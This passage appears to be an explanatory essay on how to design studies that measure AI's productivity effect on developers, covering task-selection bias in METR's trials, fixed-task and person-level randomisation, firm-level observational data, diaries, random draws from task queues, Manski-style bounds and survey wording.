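Both mistakes can occur in the same organisation, and the average can hide them. At $c = 4$, suppose half the staff are hesitant and hand over only the easiest 20% of their tasks, while the other half hand over 80%. The average is 50%, not far from the ideal 40%. But the hesitant half save 7.5% of their time and the others save nothing, so the organisation saves less than 4% when it could have saved 10%. The half who save nothing also account for four-fifths of the tasks in its logs.

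## Study designs that reduce the distortion

A study can deal with task selection by taking the choice of tasks away from participants or by recording enough about the missing tasks to correct for them. In February 2026, after selection had compromised its second trial, METR listed six other ways to study AI's effect on developers: shorter and more intensive experiments, experiments with fixed tasks, randomising people instead of tasks, observational data, questionnaires, and evaluations of agents working alone. Most of these methods remove one kind of selection but leave or add another.

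### Shorter trials and higher pay

METR expects short, intense and perhaps better-paid experiments to bring back some of the people who declined to take part and some of the tasks that participants withheld. Someone who won't give up AI for half their work over several months might agree to do so for a week, especially if the pay is good.

The main cost is pay. If the 800 tasks in METR's second trial had taken two hours each, paying the original rate of $150 an hour would have raised the total from $80,000 to $240,000. METR expects trials to become more expensive as AI improves. In its survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, although METR considers this weak evidence.

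In a short trial, participants can also more easily withhold a task they dread doing without AI by putting it off until the following week. Short trials therefore work best with a task list that participants cannot change.

### The same tasks for everyone

If the organisers supply the tasks, participants cannot withhold any. METR's pilot used a fixed research task and gave both groups a Claude model, so nobody had to work without AI. That should make recruitment easier, but the design measures only the advantage of one model over another.

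An analyst could multiply a series of such results to estimate the gain over having no AI. If one new model makes people 1.8 times faster than its predecessor did, and the next makes them 1.5 times faster than that, the combined speed-up is 2.7 times. This works only if the task stays relevant. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* gives the example of basic React components (building blocks of web pages), which engineers spent a lot of time writing by hand until Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely automated the work. A later model's speed-up on React components would be little evidence of how much it helps engineers who have moved on to other work.

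In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) randomised who could use an agent to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning and social-science papers from the papers' code. Using an agent more than halved the time taken. The true gain was probably larger, because a fifth of the unassisted sessions hit the three-hour limit, while every assisted session finished.

A time limit hides part of the gain when it cuts off slow unassisted sessions. Suppose four unassisted sessions take 1.5 hours each and a fifth would take six hours but is stopped at three. The recorded average is 1.8 hours instead of 2.4. If people with AI average 0.9 hours, the measured speedup is 2 times instead of 2.7. Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was also small.

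In studies with fixed tasks, the evaluator chooses the tasks instead of the participants. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) cites an experiment in which developers with an AI assistant finished a JavaScript task 55.8% faster. According to *How to Be Wrong*, a lesson on measuring AI productivity, the developers had to write a web server from scratch and had no other obligations that day. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) argues that studies with assigned tasks don't show whether developers get more done in their actual work. The LessWrong post predicts that the evaluator's choice of tasks will bias results in favour of AI, since evaluators prefer tasks that are easy to grade.

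### Randomising people instead of tasks

One design assigns each participant to use AI for all their tasks or for none. Leaving a task out of the study then doesn't spare anyone from doing it without AI. However, half the participants must give up AI entirely, so METR expects more people to refuse to join.

METR also warns that this design, which randomizes people instead of tasks, is less able to detect an effect. One group may look faster only because it has faster people in it, a problem that is avoided when each developer does some tasks with AI and some without. If the logarithm of people's output has a standard deviation of 0.5, the 57 developers in METR's second trial would give a 95% confidence interval from about 23% below the estimated ratio of the two groups' output to 30% above it. Narrowing this to 5% either way would take about 1,500 people.

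Even fixed tasks don't solve this problem. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models with strong benchmark scores helped novices do laboratory work. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced success or more than doubled it.

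Large employers can recruit enough people for field experiments. *From Determinism to Delegation* reports that three such experiments, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm, together found that access to an AI assistant increased completed tasks by 26%. Less experienced developers gained most. The experiments predate today's agents, but they measured the gain from access on people's ordinary work. Because they counted completed tasks, switching to quick, unimportant tasks would still have raised the result.

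The benefits of AI can also spread between colleagues. If a developer in the group with AI fixes a bug for a teammate in the group without it, the teammate gets faster too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the way people affect one another, which may mean assigning whole teams. Assigning teams makes the results less precise, since a company has far fewer teams than people. The paper also recommends watching for people who use AI when they shouldn't, and keeping the model version fixed.

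An AI developer could avoid the problem of refusal by randomising the order in which teams receive a new model. Each team would keep the old model until its turn came. As in METR's pilot, this would measure the new model's advantage over the old one.

### Records that cover all the work

Observational data are cheaper, but comparing people who use AI with people who don't is a poor way to use them. *How to Be Wrong* calls this the most common design flaw in industry reports on AI productivity and explains that early adopters are more likely to be high performers already.

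*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares firms that adopted AI at different times. It uses about 300 million records from 718 firms, covering code, calendars and task-tracking software. Suppose a firm's output rises from 100 to 115 after it adopts AI, while output at similar firms that have not yet adopted it rises from 100 to 108. The method attributes the extra seven points to AI.

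After firms adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant increase in the number of tracked tasks that firms finished, and they could rule out an increase above 12%. They found no evidence that the tasks had become larger, which would have hidden a gain. They attribute the gap to code review, which became slower and led to more revisions.

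These outcomes cover work done with and without AI, so the results don't depend on which tasks engineers gave to AI. Selection could still occur between firms. If firms that were about to grow adopted agents sooner, the estimated effect of AI would include that growth. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depended largely on how long security reviews, legal approval and small pilots took. Their estimates are also averages that include engineers who had access to AI but never used it, so they are suitable for judging a firm's decision to adopt AI but not how much a heavy user gains.

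Individual researchers can do the equivalent by recording their whole working day, including the hours without AI. In the ten-task example, a diary would include the 16 hours missing from the log of AI sessions. If the researcher also estimates correctly that the two fast tasks would have taken four hours by hand, the correct speedup is 20 / 16.4 = 1.22. The researcher should also note in each entry whether they would have done the task without AI, because tasks they would otherwise have skipped inflate the result.

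Diaries are tiresome to keep and intrusive to share. Asking people at random moments what they are doing, and whether it involves AI, takes less of their time. If the answers were independent, 400 of them would be enough to estimate the share of working time that involves AI to within about five percentage points. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so a study would need more than 400. Even a complete diary relies on people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI.

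### Listing tasks before mentioning the coin toss

Developers in METR's trials knew when they submitted a task that they might have to do it without AI. Researchers could instead ask participants to list everything they plan to do in the next two weeks, and only then explain that they may use AI only on randomly selected tasks from the list. Participants would then have no reason to leave out the tasks that suit AI best.

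Participants must still give informed consent to the trial, so the organiser can ask them twice, first for permission to study their task lists and then for agreement to random assignment. Some people would drop out at the second request, but the organiser would already have their lists and could check whether their work looked more suitable for AI than the work of those who stayed. This works only once per person, because people who have been through it would expect random assignment the next time they wrote a list.

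Participants could also agree to everything and then never do the tasks they dislike. This is less harmful than withholding tasks, because the organiser knows which tasks are missing and which group they belonged to.

A task list made now will include some tasks that people do only because they have AI. METR thinks the tasks in its own trials probably fell somewhere between these new tasks and the old ones people did before AI. Measuring uplift on old tasks requires a list that reflects work without AI, and METR (2026) gives the example of an average workday in 2021. A task list saved from that year would work if the solutions had not since entered the models' training data.

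### Random draws from a project queue

Many software teams keep a queue of pending tasks. An evaluator could draw tasks from the queue at random and randomly assign each one to a person with AI, a person without AI or an agent working alone. Neither the participants nor the evaluator would choose the tasks.

Suppose a team draws 300 tasks and randomly assigns 100 each to people without AI, people with AI, and agents working alone. A reviewer who doesn't know who did the work accepts 85, 93, and 50 results, respectively. Access to AI raised people's acceptance rate by eight percentage points, and people with AI are 43 points ahead of agents alone. An analyst can compare these rates directly because the three sets of tasks differ only by chance. None of the 43-point gap comes from people giving agents only the tasks they were likely to complete. That selection is the problem with comparing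 a benchmark score to a success rate from logs.

Even 100 tasks per group is a small sample. The agents' 50% has a margin of error of about ten points, and chance alone could just about explain the eight-point difference. Recording the hours as well would let researchers measure the uplift in time.

Researchers need to judge the work of all three groups by the same standard. METR's *研究笔记*, the Chinese version of its index of research notes, summarises a finding that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. If researchers used automatic tests to judge the agents' work but asked colleagues to judge the people's work, the comparison would overstate the agents' performance.

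The agents also need the same software as the people who work with them. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of 39 reproduction tasks when it ran in Codex, but only 51.3% in a different agent program.

*we need to get serious about uplift studies* calls the difference in performance between a person with AI and AI alone the "cyborg gap", and suggests tracking it to see when, and in which fields, people stop contributing. Testing people without AI on the same tasks can also help. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, found that the best predictor of whether AI helped was whether people or AI did better alone. People with AI did far better than people without it when AI alone was stronger than people alone, but not when people were stronger. An agent's score can therefore help predict how much people gain from using AI, at least when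 both are measured on the same tasks.

The LessWrong post puts the cost of testing people with one new model at about $10,000 for 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI, and perhaps ten times as much for specialists. The lower figure works out to $200 an hour. At that rate, if the same tasks took five hours each without AI, the unassisted group would cost $50,000, so the comparison costs more when AI saves more time. The team would also have to redo whatever the agents got wrong.

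A queue contains only work that somebody wrote down, so it leaves out most meetings and much of the thinking about what to study next. Random assignment may also give people tasks that a colleague with more background would normally do, which could make AI look more useful than it is. And some people will still refuse to work without AI.

### Putting limits on what is missing

When tasks are missing from a trial, an analyst can calculate how much those tasks could change the result. The economist Charles Manski showed in 1990 that if every outcome has a known minimum and maximum, an analyst can work out a range for the average even when some outcomes are missing. Further assumptions narrow the range, and readers who doubt an assumption can see the range without it.

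Let $s$ be the share of time that AI saves on submitted tasks, $b$ the share it would save on withheld tasks, and $w$ the withheld tasks' share of all the work, in hours without AI. The true saving is

$$(1-w)\,s + w\,b.$$

METR's second trial found that its new developers spent 4% less time on submitted tasks with AI. If we treat this as a change in total hours and assume that AI would help at least as much on the withheld tasks, then $b$, the fraction of time AI would save on those tasks, is at least 0.04. It is at most 1, because AI cannot save more than all of the time.

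| Withheld tasks as a share of all work | Lowest possible saving | Highest possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 23% |
| 40% | 4% | 42% |

The range widens in proportion to $w$, so the withheld share is worth knowing. METR reported the share of developers who withheld tasks, but not the share of work they withheld. A trial could ask participants at the end how many hours of work they had withheld.

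We get the highest savings by assuming that withheld tasks would take no time with AI. Capping the savings on those tasks at a more realistic 90% lowers the 23% only to 21%. The assumption that AI helps at least as much on withheld tasks matters more. If we drop it and allow that AI might double the time those tasks take, the range for a withheld share of 20% runs from 17% more time to 23% less.

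The table leaves out sampling error, which was large in METR's trial. The trial's confidence interval ran from 15% less time to 9% more. Applying the formula to those two values, with a withheld share of 20%, widens the range to between 32% less time and 9% more. The calculation also leaves out everyone who refused to take part.

David Lee's 2009 method cannot correct for withheld tasks. It trims a surplus of finished tasks from one group, but withheld tasks drop out before random assignment, so neither group has a surplus to trim.

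### Better survey questions

Surveys are cheap enough for an AI company to run often, and careful wording makes it clearer which tasks people have in mind. In the earlier example, someone's only gain from AI was a website built in four hours. They should report a gain of 3.9 times if asked how long the week's work would have taken without AI, no gain if asked only about work they would have done even without AI, and something in between if asked about the *value* of their work.

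METR recommends asking about value because it is closer to what matters for AI progress, though it admits that value is harder for respondents to think about. Excluding work that people would not otherwise have done is easier to explain, but it also excludes highly valuable new work.

METR also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who are closer to being experts on whether spending on AI pays off. They see what a team delivers, but like everyone else they have to imagine what the same team would deliver without AI. Managers may also have chosen the tool themselves.

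However a survey question is worded, people may not know the answer. Wittig (2026) found that positive effects were more common in measures of perception than in objective ones in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a systematic review of research on AI coding assistants. METR knows of only one study that collected both survey answers and measured times from the same people. In that study, METR's own first trial, developers overestimated their gains. A company could survey all its staff, run a small trial on a random sample of them, and use the results to correct everyone's survey answers.

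Another of METR's ideas is to ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI for a month, and then take it away from some of them. Respondents would have a reason to think about their answers because they might lose access. If those who lost access were chosen at random, they would also form a comparison group without AI.

### Choosing a design

Unlike these studies of individual work, METR's assessment of Anthropic directly measured how fast a laboratory is progressing, by tracking the results of successive models. Lorica cautions that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so benchmark selection remains a problem even there.

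| Question | Design |
|---|---|
| How much time does AI save on the work people planned to do? | List the tasks before mentioning the coin toss, then randomise each task |
| What does access to AI do for a team's whole output? | Randomise teams, or compare early and late adopters, and count finished work |
| How does a person with AI compare with an agent alone? | Random draws from a project queue, with the same reviewer for everyone |
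| How much more does a new model help than the old one? | A fixed task with random assignment to models |
| How much of people's work involves AI? | Records of the whole working day |
| How much could withheld tasks change a trial's result? | Ask for the withheld hours and calculate bounds |
| Has people's work become more valuable? | Questions about value, including to managers, checked against finished work |
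| Is a laboratory making faster progress? | Track the results of its successive models, then look for the causes |
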